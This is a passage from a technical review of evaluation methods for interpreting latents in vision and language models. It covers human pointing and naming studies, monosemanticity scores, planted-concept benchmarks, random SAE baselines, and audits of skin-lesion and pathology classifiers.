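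The pointing score, which the paper calls localizability, compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

s = p / 2m if p is less than m, and s = ½ + (p − m) / 2(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose a unit is active on a small patch, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activation. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 95% of the others scores 0.875, and a click on one with higher activation than 60% scores 0.375.

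Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but that is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. A click at a random position scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, or 0.35 in this example. This difference shouldn't have produced their main result, because it lowers the scores for units with small active areas, and models with more concentrated activity did best. People also tend to look at the main object rather than click at random, so clicks from people who had seen only the new photograph would make a better baseline.

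They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between a description and the nine photographs, each cropped around the spot where the unit is most active. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35. Agreement is the similarity, measured by a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same unit. The table gives the results, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

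| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (class labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (class labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than the same-sized ViT-B on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. The smaller ViT-S was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 at pointing. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell behind CLIP and DINOv3, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place.

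People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's units, even though they agreed least on how to describe them and DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score. The differences in confidence are small, so this isn't strong evidence that DINOv2 is unusually misleading. But it does suggest that an analyst's confidence that they understand a latent is a poor guide to whether they do.

### Six models are six data points

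Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that correlate with how understandable its latents are. The strongest was locality, or how much a unit's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.99 with plausibility. Agreement with people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had correlations of about 0.85. Accuracy at classifying photographs did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores.

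Each of these rank correlations is based on six points, one per model, however many people took part. With six points and no ties, an exact test requires a correlation of about 0.89 for significance at the usual 5% level, so 0.85 isn't significant. The paper also reports more than thirty such correlations, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. The correlation for locality is strong enough to take seriously, and it makes sense, because a small active area gives people something definite to look at. But as Colin and colleagues acknowledge, locality might also be correlated with some other difference between the six models.

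With so few models, it is even harder to show that two things are unrelated. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at labelling the parts of a scene was −0.77, which would be a strong relationship if it held up with more models. It wasn't significant, and the paper counts it as evidence that performance and interpretability are independent. But the data seem equally compatible with better models being harder to understand.

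The study also provides little evidence about any single latent. A pilot had shown that testing more units gives a steadier average for a model than testing the same units more often. The researchers therefore spread 1,677 pointing trials per model over 545 to 1,305 units, or one to three trials per unit. This is sensible for comparing models, but an analyst who wants to check whether one latent represents horses needs many responses to that latent.

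### Understanding a latent and matching a property

All four tasks measure whether people can understand what a latent responds to. This is a different question from whether the latent matches a property someone stated beforehand, and the two can have different answers. The table shows what would probably happen with a latent that responds to grass and whose top images all show horses on pasture.

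| Task | Example trial | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Five horses on pasture and a fire engine | The fire engine, which is correct |
| Forced choice | A new horse on pasture or a new fire engine | The horse, which is correct |
| Naming | Describe what the top images show | "Horse", with high agreement |
| Pointing | Heatmaps on the grass, then a new horse on pasture | A click on the grass, which is correct |

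This latent would do well on every task, and only the pointing task suggests that it isn't about horses. Participants who saw only the top images without heatmaps, as in many naming studies, would have no way to tell that it isn't.

Failing these tasks doesn't rule out a match either. A latent might respond to a marking that birdwatchers use to identify a species, but most crowd workers have no word for it and don't know where to look. People who can recognize such a property set the standard for it, so they should be the ones to take the test.

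The forced-choice task can be adapted to test whether a latent matches a human-defined property. The analyst first writes down the property, such as "horse", then gives participants that word and no reference images. Each trial shows two new photographs, and the participant chooses the one that should activate the latent more if it responds to horses. Some trials need to pair a photograph of a horse on a beach with one of an empty pasture. Participants will choose the beach, and if the latent responds to grass instead, they will be wrong nearly every time. A score far below 50% on these trials would reveal the mistake much more clearly than a slightly low average over ordinary photographs.

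A useful comparison would be to run the same trials with a second group, who see the latent's top images but no name. If that group predicts the latent better than the group given the word, the images carry information missing from the word.

### Raters who already know the name

People tend to see what a name describes once they have heard it. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw identical explanations of a network's decision confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions. A rater who reads "horse" above nine pictures of horses on pasture has no reason to consider whether the latent responds to the grass.

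Naming studies give some idea of how much the order matters. In Ghorbani and colleagues' study, participants came up with the words themselves, and 56% gave the most common one. Graziani and colleagues also collected free labels, but then showed participants labels that others had written and asked whether they agreed. Agreement was above 91% for every question. The studies used different concepts, and someone who wrote "wheel" can honestly agree with "tyre", so confirmation bias explains at most part of the gap. But 91% agreement with a name doesn't mean that 91% of people would have thought of it.

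The same problem affects ratings of how clear a concept is. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), a study of text, raters saw three examples of a concept with a written summary and judged whether the concept's meaning was clear. A well-written summary could raise the rating even if the examples had little in common. The study also included an intruder task, which needs no summary.

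Bias can also enter earlier, when the analyst decides what to look for. Graziani and colleagues point out that when users choose which concepts to test, they pick the ones they expect and neglect the rest. Their method finds directions without requiring users to specify concepts, though someone still has to interpret those directions.

Several designs keep the name from influencing the rater:

- Participants describe the latent before they see any proposed name, as in Colin and colleagues' study and in Schwettmann and colleagues' work on image generators.
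- One group writes descriptions, and another group has to match each description to the right latent among several.
- Raters choose from a list that includes rivals, such as "horse", "pasture", "fence" and "none of these".
- Raters judge whether each photograph contains a horse without knowing how strongly it activates the latent, and the analyst does the comparison.

Any study that shows raters names for latents can easily include some wrong ones. Suppose raters accept "horse" for 90% of a set of horse latents, but also accept "pasture" for 85% of them. Their approval is then weak evidence of which name is right. The wrong names have to be plausible, because even very biased raters will reject "fire engine" for pictures of horses.

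### Names that models propose and test

For large SAEs, researchers usually have a model propose the names. The simplest method searches a long list of words for the one whose CLIP embedding best fits a unit's top images. Other methods have a vision-language model write a free-form description. Both approaches give every unit a name, including units that don't respond to anything in particular.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test of the name on new images. Their method, SIEVE, works on single neurons:

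1. Keep the neurons that have a clear preference, meaning that their activation on the top 1% of photographs is many times their typical activation. Take the 20 strongest photographs for each.
2. Crop the photographs to the region where the neuron is active, and group similar crops.
3. Use CLIP to find the two phrases on a fixed list that best fit each group.
4. Have an image generator draw pictures from each phrase, and record the share that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

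This share is called the activation rate. For one neuron, CLIP proposed a phrase about small round whiskers and another about a curly, dense coat. Both fitted some of the top images, but the activation rate was 26% for the whiskers phrase and 98% for the coat phrase. A rater looking only at the top images might well have accepted both.

For ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for SIEVE's names, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also chooses names with CLIP. But this comparison favours SIEVE, because its verification step discards names with below-average rates before the average is computed again. If five names have rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the average is 60%. Dropping the two below it raises the average to 80% without improving any name. Without the verification step, SIEVE averaged 73%, which is probably the fairer figure, although SIEVE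 also skips neurons without a clear preference. Dropping bad names is still useful to someone who wants only reliable ones.

The activation rate is a form of what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, so it can't show that a name is too narrow. Ji and colleagues consider it an advantage that SIEVE's names are more detailed, for example "short dense coat" where another method gives "dog". But pictures drawn from "short dense coat" may well show dogs, which would activate a dog neuron too. Testing the neuron on long-haired dogs and on short-haired animals other than dogs would help decide which name is better.

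Generating new pictures doesn't remove the problem of correlated photographs, because image generators learn the same correlations as image-editing models. A generator prompted for a horse will often put it on grass, so a grass neuron could get a high activation rate for "horse". Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence the result. More specific prompts would help a great deal. An analyst can generate pictures of "a horse on a beach" and "an empty pasture", check that they show what the prompts describe, and then compare the neuron's activation rates for the two.

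The test also works less well for unusual images. On a network trained on satellite photographs, SIEVE's average rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from the satellite photographs, so a low rate there could mean that the name was wrong or just that the pictures were too unlike the photographs.

### Scoring how alike the top images are

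Some automatic scores use no names at all. They assume that a latent stands for one thing if the images that activate it are alike. The best known for vision models is the MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A separate model, the encoder, turns every image into an embedding. The score is then a weighted average of the similarity between images:

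MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢ aⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images i and j, aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. Pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly therefore count most. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but a latent that is inactive on most images could then never score near 1, and some of the reported ones do.)

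To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two latents and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and over 90% when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity as people see it. But people would also call 16 pictures of horses on pasture similar and focused, whether the latent responds to the horses, the pasture or something else in the images.

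The size of the score depends heavily on the encoder. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. Both figures probably mostly reflect the average similarity of any two photographs in each encoder's latent space, because a raw neuron is rarely inactive and so nearly every pair gets some weight. The choice of encoder had little effect on how well the score matched people's judgments of which of two latents was more focused, so rankings seem more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

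In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) attributed the difference to how crowded each encoder's latent space is. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP's always the highest. A score of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable with CLIP but impressive with DINOv3.

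Their alternative, which needs no encoder, describes each image by the set of SAE units active on it and measures the overlap between two images as the IoU of their sets. A latent's score is the average overlap between pairs of images that activate it. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a unit for bird wings, which should often be active together with units for beaks and feathers.

For the same reason, a coherent latent is not necessarily a good match. Suppose one latent is active only on horses in pastures, and each of its images activates the same three units, for horse, grass and fence, so the overlap is 1. Another latent is active on horses anywhere. A horse in a pasture and a horse on a beach might share only the horse unit out of five (horse, grass, fence, sand and sea), for an overlap of 0.2. The second latent matches "horse" better but gets the lower score. The MonoSemanticity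 score has the same tendency, since a shared background makes two photographs more alike.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A model that scores names can make the same mistakes as the model under test. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score how plausible people's descriptions were, and the same version of CLIP was one of the six models they compared. If CLIP confuses two properties, its units may mix them, and it may score a description of either one as plausible.

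The researchers checked for this by rescoring the descriptions with six other vision-language models. For individual descriptions, the new scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 with the original ones. ViT-B stayed ahead of all four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last, even when SigLIP was the judge. But CLIP, which the original judge ranked first among the foundation models, dropped to third when BLIP was the judge. The choice of judge therefore partly affects the order among the foundation models, but not the main comparison.

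Changing the judge exposes mistakes that are peculiar to one model. It helps less with mistakes that come from the training data, because nearly all vision-language models learn from images and captions on the web, where horses are often shown on grass. If three judges each mislabel 10% of photographs, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they all mislabel the same photographs. In the second case, the agreement between the judges also makes the labels look reliable.

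Those shared mistakes can hide the evidence that a latent has the wrong name. In the earlier collection of 100 photographs, a latent that follows grass agrees with correct horse labels 90 times. If a judge labels every pasture "horse" and misses every horse off the grass, the same latent agrees with the judge's labels 100 times. The only ten photographs that counted against naming the latent "horse" now appear to support that name. This is a realistic worry for CLIP, which tends to give high scores to things that the scene only suggests.

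A pipeline can repeat the same error at each step. SIEVE uses CLIP to propose names for neurons and Stable Diffusion to generate the images that test them, and Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with text encoders from the CLIP family. CLIP can't directly influence the neuron's measured response. But if both models associate "horse" with pasture, the test will confirm the name "horse" for a neuron that responds to grass.

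Human labels can break this circularity, and few are needed, because only the photographs that distinguish the competing explanations need labels. An analyst could collect 50 photographs of horses away from grass and 50 of pastures without horses, have people confirm what they show, and run the judge on all 100. If the judge reports horses in 30 of the 50 pastures, its scores can't rule out that a supposed horse latent responds to grass. It may still be reliable for other latents, such as one that responds to fire engines.

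## Planted concepts and random baselines

When a method finds no horse latent in a network, the method may have missed it, or the network may never have had one. Researchers can't tell which from photographs, because nobody has a full list of what a trained network represents. Instead, they build data whose true factors they know and check whether the method recovers them. Pahde and colleagues did this for a single factor by adding time stamps to photographs of skin.

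A high score can also mislead, so researchers run the same test on something that cannot have learned the concept, such as the untrained SAE that Klotz and colleagues used. If a random SAE scores 80% and a trained one scores 82%, the result is little evidence that the trained one learned anything.

### A recovery score for three factors and three latents

The usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In its common form, it pairs each latent with a different factor to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations across pairs. It uses absolute values because a latent that is low for horses is as informative as one that is high.

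Suppose generated pictures vary in three independent factors, each with variance 1: the amount of horse (h), the amount of grass (g) and the light (l). An optimiser returns three latents, with these correlations:

| Latent | Horse | Grass | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8h + 0.6g | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6h + 0.8g | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best pairing runs down the diagonal, so the MCC is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.87, which is high even though two of the three latents mix horse with grass.

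Now suppose horse and grass have a correlation of 0.8 in the pictures, and the latents stay as they are. The correlation between the first latent and horse becomes

(0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8) / √(1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

By symmetry, the second latent has the same correlation with grass, so the MCC rises to 0.98 even though the latents are just as mixed as before. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the score of a mixed set of latents approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated. The simplest precaution is to compute the score on pictures in which the factors vary independently.

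The MCC also ignores factors that the optimiser missed, because it counts only matched pairs. If the optimiser had returned only the third latent, the score would be a perfect 1. With few images, the score can also be high by chance. Joshi and colleagues got 0.83 for pure noise when there were just twice as many samples as latents. They call the score unreliable once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples, so an SAE with 100,000 units would need about a million images. They advise reporting the score for pure noise next to the real one.

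### Good reconstruction without the true features

SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input, so it matters whether one that does this well has also found the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data with planted features that occurred independently of each other. They trained four SAE designs with settings that fitted the data. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, did much better.

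The earlier principal component analysis example had a similar gap. Its "horse plus grass" latent explains 90% of the variance but recovers neither property. Correlation caused that gap, but it can't explain the one in the synthetic data, where the features were independent. But a large dictionary can approximate the same point in many ways, most of which don't use the true directions.

This experiment shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery, even on data that suit SAEs. The 9% recovery rate may not apply to SAEs trained on real networks, because real features may differ from planted ones in how often they occur, how they overlap, and whether each one has a single direction.

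The planted features were also simpler than real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would be harder. To check, they ran the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark where features are correlated and some can occur only if a more general one does. They scored each design by the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction. At the less sparse of two settings, TopK scored 0.83. The other three designs scored 0.38 to 0.50, although they explained 84% to 89% of the variance.

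Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real network. Passing is weaker evidence that a design works, because a real network may not represent every feature this way.

Planting factors also fixes which concepts count as correct. If the planted factor is "horse" and an SAE returns one unit for brown horses and another for white ones, its recovery score falls even though both units describe the pictures accurately. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE divided up the same pictures differently.

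### Collages of known objects

Vision researchers can plant factors in the pictures themselves and let a real network process them. Leemann and colleagues did this with simple shapes. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used collages of objects, such as different kinds of gems. They made 12 datasets of 2,000 samples each. Every collage showed four different objects from a set of between 9 and 20. A pretrained vision model turned each collage into activations, and the researchers trained dictionaries on these with exactly one latent per object. For each object j, they then looked for the latent and the threshold λ that best predicted its presence:

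accuracy for j = highest share of collages where "latent above λ" agrees with "object j present"

Averaged over objects and datasets, a TopK SAE trained on DINOv2 activations scored 0.81, principal component analysis 0.80 and clustering 0.77. The researchers' own design, the archetypal SAE, scored 0.95. It requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or of cluster centres that stand in for them. Results for three other vision models were similar.

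The baseline for these figures is a dead latent, one that is never active, which is correct for every collage that lacks the object. In a set of c objects, each object is missing from a fraction 1 − 4/c of the collages, so a dead latent scores 0.56 with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20. If the 12 datasets cover each size from 9 to 20 once, a dead latent would average 0.71. The TopK SAE would then cover about a third of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score, and the archetypal SAE about four fifths. Relative to the baseline, the archetypal SAE's advantage is larger than in the raw figures, and the TopK SAE's result is much less impressive.

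The test shows whether a method can separate several objects in one picture when it is given the number of kinds of object. An analyst with ordinary photographs doesn't know that number. The collages also combine objects at random, so no two kinds regularly appear together and a latent can't score well on one by detecting the other.

Fel and colleagues also retrained each dictionary with different random starting values, paired the directions from two runs, and averaged their cosine similarities. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54, and a slightly relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93. Such scores also need a random baseline, because even two random dictionaries have some similarity under the best pairing. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports runs with limited computing power in which reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity between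 dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee recovery either. A version of non-negative matrix factorisation was the most stable method on DINOv2, at 0.93, but it had the lowest collage accuracy, at 0.76.

### Planted concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, planted correlated concepts in text rather than images. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 English sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To correlate two values, such as "science" and "positive", they oversampled sentences that had both, varying the correlation from none to complete. They trained SAEs and probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

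Only the sentences used to train the SAEs and probes changed, not the language models. An analyst is in the same position when studying an already trained network with an image collection in which nearly every horse stands on grass.

They scored recovery with a version of the MCC. For each value, they picked the latent with the highest correlation in the training sentences, then measured its correlation on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. A latent that follows "science" might be picked for "positive", but it would score close to zero on the test sentences. This avoids the inflation in the horse and grass example.

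Probes recovered the concepts best until the correlation reached 0.9, where their scores dropped sharply. Scores for probes and one SAE design were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5. Scores for another design, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed level even when the correlation was complete. These scores are averages that include the values that remained independent, so they could hide some decline in the two correlated values. Still, the results suggest that a moderate correlation does limited harm if the network represents the concepts separately.

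Most SAE units were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. Probes improved little when given more than about ten units.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could steer one concept without disturbing the others. They raised the best unit for a concept's value to five times its highest activation and measured the changes with probes on the last layer. Selectivity was the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Across three SAE designs and both models, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84.

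Those selectivity scores are low partly because the sum covers seven to nine other values. At a selectivity of 0.5 with eight other values, each of them moves on average a quarter as much as the target. That is still a substantial disturbance for units that looked cleanly separated in the correlational tests. The disturbance was similar whether the planted correlation was 0.1 or 0.9, so the training sentences were probably not the main cause. Steering two units together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so units can each change several concepts without interfering with each other.

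The design Mueller and colleagues used would carry over to photographs, but their numerical results don't, because they come from four simple concepts and sentences from an artificial grammar. One could make collages in which 90% of the horses appear next to a patch of grass, train an SAE on them, and score it on collages in which horses and grass appear independently.

### SAEs with random parts

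For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues relied on random baselines. They trained SAEs in the normal way except for one constraint:

- a **frozen decoder** keeps its random directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns;
- a **soft-frozen decoder** can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point;
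- a **frozen encoder** keeps random weights, so each unit responds to a random direction in latent space, and the decoder learns to make the best of that.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests. For interpretability, one language model described what a unit responds to, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the single unit that best separated texts with and without a given property. For causal editing, they replaced the latents for one word with those for another. Replacing Paris's latents with Tokyo's, for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

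The baselines scored nearly as high as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table gives more detail for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
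| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Different baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs on probing and on editing, but none did so on both. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tests. Each comparison had only three runs per version, so there may be undetected differences in some of the other 19.

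The two decoder baselines are also only partly random. They train their encoders freely, and the encoder computes the latents, so the latents can still learn to follow a property. The soft-frozen directions can also move quite far. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a true feature to 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This freedom to move therefore explains only a little of the baseline's success.

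The frozen encoder is the cleanest control, because training can't change what its units respond to. It did worse than the headline figures, but about 30% of its units still had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. On probing, its lead over guessing was more than 60% of the trained SAE's, probably because the test uses the best of tens of thousands of units.

The baseline for the editing scores is 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing would get, because the scores average how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. The near ties between trained and frozen SAEs there mostly show that neither could edit much.

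All these figures come from language models. The only evidence from vision is Korznikov and colleagues' comparison by eye of images that activate units of trained and fully random SAEs in four layers of CLIP. Some trained units in two of the layers represented clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. They gave no scores and didn't train the three constrained baselines on CLIP, so it is unclear how close those baselines would come to trained SAEs on images. Klotz and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the test, since their untrained SAE matched some labels but hardly responded to edited pictures.

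### Bad latents or a bad test

When a random SAE scores as well as a trained one, the trained one may have learned little, or the test may be unable to detect what it learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Telling the two explanations apart also requires a perfect SAE as a control.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) from *SynthSAEBench*, whose main model has 16,384 planted features. This SAE has the true directions and activations of 4,096 of those features. Chanin compared it with 35 trained SAEs of the same size on synthetic versions of common tests.

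One test addresses the horses-and-grass problem by training a deliberately biased probe on two features that occur together, switching off the SAE units most associated with the unwanted feature, and measuring how much of the bias disappears. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. When the test switched off 500 units instead of the usual 10, SAEs with better recovery tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Results on this test, good or poor, are therefore weak evidence of an SAE's quality.

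Sparse probing did better. For single planted features, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.70 with one unit and 0.76 with four. With 16 units, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, but recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so SAEs that tie near the maximum probing score can differ widely in recovery. This doesn't explain the near ties in probing scores that Korznikov and colleagues found, because they probed with one unit and the scores were well below the maximum.

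An analyst can add a perfect control to a test on photographs by creating an artificial latent that copies the horse labels. If any real latent scores higher than this one as a match for "horse", the test is flawed.

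## Audits of working classifiers and image collections

Researchers don't plant known concepts in a classifier trained on real photographs, so an auditor needs another standard for judging the concepts it learns. In medicine, the auditor can use the visual signs that doctors have written down. For melanoma, a skin cancer, a popular guide is the ABCDE rule: Asymmetry, an irregular Border, varied Colour, a large Diameter, and Evolving, meaning that the mole changes over time.

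### Rulers, plasters and red skin

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used this rule to audit a network that they had trained to tell melanoma from other skin lesions. Their method names neurons in four steps:

1. For each of the 512 neurons in a late layer, find the 20 test photographs that activate it most, and crop them to the region that matters.
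2. Turn the crops into embeddings with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, and average them.
3. Compare this average with the embeddings of phrases such as "ragged border" or "ruler", and subtract the similarity to an empty phrase.
4. Estimate how much the neuron contributes to the answers "melanoma" and "other".

The researchers sorted the phrases into signs of melanoma, signs of other conditions, and things that shouldn't matter, such as hair, ink markings, rulers and plasters. Some neurons matched recognised signs of melanoma, such as irregular streaks, while others matched a measuring scale, a blue plaster or red skin. The network relied strongly on the plaster and red-skin neurons for the answer "other", and used the scale neuron slightly more for "melanoma" than for "other". None of the melanomas in the test set had a plaster or red skin. If the same was true of the training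 photographs, the network could have learned that either one rules out melanoma.

The method runs without human input, so the names come from the CLIP model. The best check on these names was an attempt to repair the network. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 neurons with unwanted names, then added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean photographs. The network's sensitivity to these artefacts fell only slightly, so other neurons must have carried much of the same information, although the names may still have been right. Retraining the network on photographs with the artefacts added at random reduced its sensitivity much more.

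The network treated red skin as evidence for "other", so a red tint should have made that answer more likely. Instead, the tint lowered accuracy on lesions that really were "other", and still lowered it by over 20% after the repair. This may be because the tint covered the whole picture, including the lesion, whose colour is a genuine sign. Alternatively, the "red skin" neurons may respond to something that usually accompanies red skin. Reddening only the skin around the lesion would help to separate these explanations.

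### Dermatologists compare pairs of pictures

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin classifiers, including two smartphone apps, and had doctors name the visual properties involved. They examined each classifier's final score, not its internal neurons. For each classifier, they trained image generators to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They designed the training so that the generators would change only features that affected the score.

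Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which. They first chose the picture that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. The final set contained 192 photographs, each redrawn for all five classifiers. About half were dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin, and the rest were ordinary clinical photographs.

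The most frequent difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion. Classifiers usually scored darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, which scored darker lesions as more benign in dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. The dermatologists also noted differences that had little to do with the lesion, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, and the pinkness of the background. Some classifiers gave more malignant scores when the background was pinker, and others gave more benign ones.

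Colour is easy to change without affecting anything else, so the researchers could check this last finding directly. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. Pinker images lowered the scores of a classifier called DeepDerm, by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised those of the app Scanoma. Both changes matched the direction the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is strong evidence that pinkness affects the two classifiers' scores. No available tool could change most of the other features in isolation, so the findings about those features depend on the generator having changed only what affected the scores.

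The dermatologists also couldn't always tell what a difference meant. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could reflect a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting, and the generator may have mixed the two. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, since a classifier that responds to either could treat patients with dark skin differently. They also acknowledge that experts may overlook patterns that only a network would use, and that the audit provides little information about things that rarely appear in the photographs, such as plasters.

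Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but some of the other classifiers were better at recognising melanoma.

### When the meaning of a sign is in dispute

Auditors may know exactly what a latent follows but be unsure, or disagree, about whether the classifier should use it. Redness around a lesion is one example. Doctors have linked it to melanoma, particularly when it forms a pink rim, but also to harmless irritated growths. DeGrave and colleagues therefore call its relevance debatable, while Dreyer and colleagues list "red skin" among the things that shouldn't matter.

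Brown spots on the surrounding skin raise the same problem. They can indicate age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Some signs also fit more than one diagnosis. Crystalline structures can indicate melanoma or another skin cancer, so the SemanticLens lists include "crystalline structures" as a sign of both melanoma and other conditions.

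Parts of the ABCDE rule are hard to apply to a single photograph. Nobody can see that a mole is evolving without an earlier picture, so the list for this criterion combines words like "growing" with visible substitutes such as "crusty surface". The list for diameter includes "larger than 6mm", which is difficult to judge without a scale. A network could usefully measure the lesion against a ruler in the photograph, or it could wrongly treat any ruler as a sign of melanoma. Enlarging only the lesion, and then removing only the ruler, would show which the network does.

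### Empty slides and pale tissue

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on UNI2, a vision model built for the stained tissue slides that pathologists check for cancer, and had GPT-4.1 name the SAE's units. To test a name, they gave GPT-4.1 the name and new images, half of which activated the unit, and asked which images showed the concept.

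With the best method of choosing contrasting examples, 70% of the images GPT-4.1 picked activated the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. The names therefore carry some information, but we can't tell why the accuracy isn't higher. A name may be wrong, the unit may mix several properties, or GPT-4.1 may be poor at recognising the named sign in tissue. Pathologists could judge the same images to help distinguish these causes.

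A parallel test on computer-generated faces, where the researchers knew the true attributes and trained probes for them, gives some idea of the best possible score. The correct names had an F1 of only 88%, and the best automatic names had 87.5%. The tissue names had an F1 of about 68%, but there were no correct names to compare them with.

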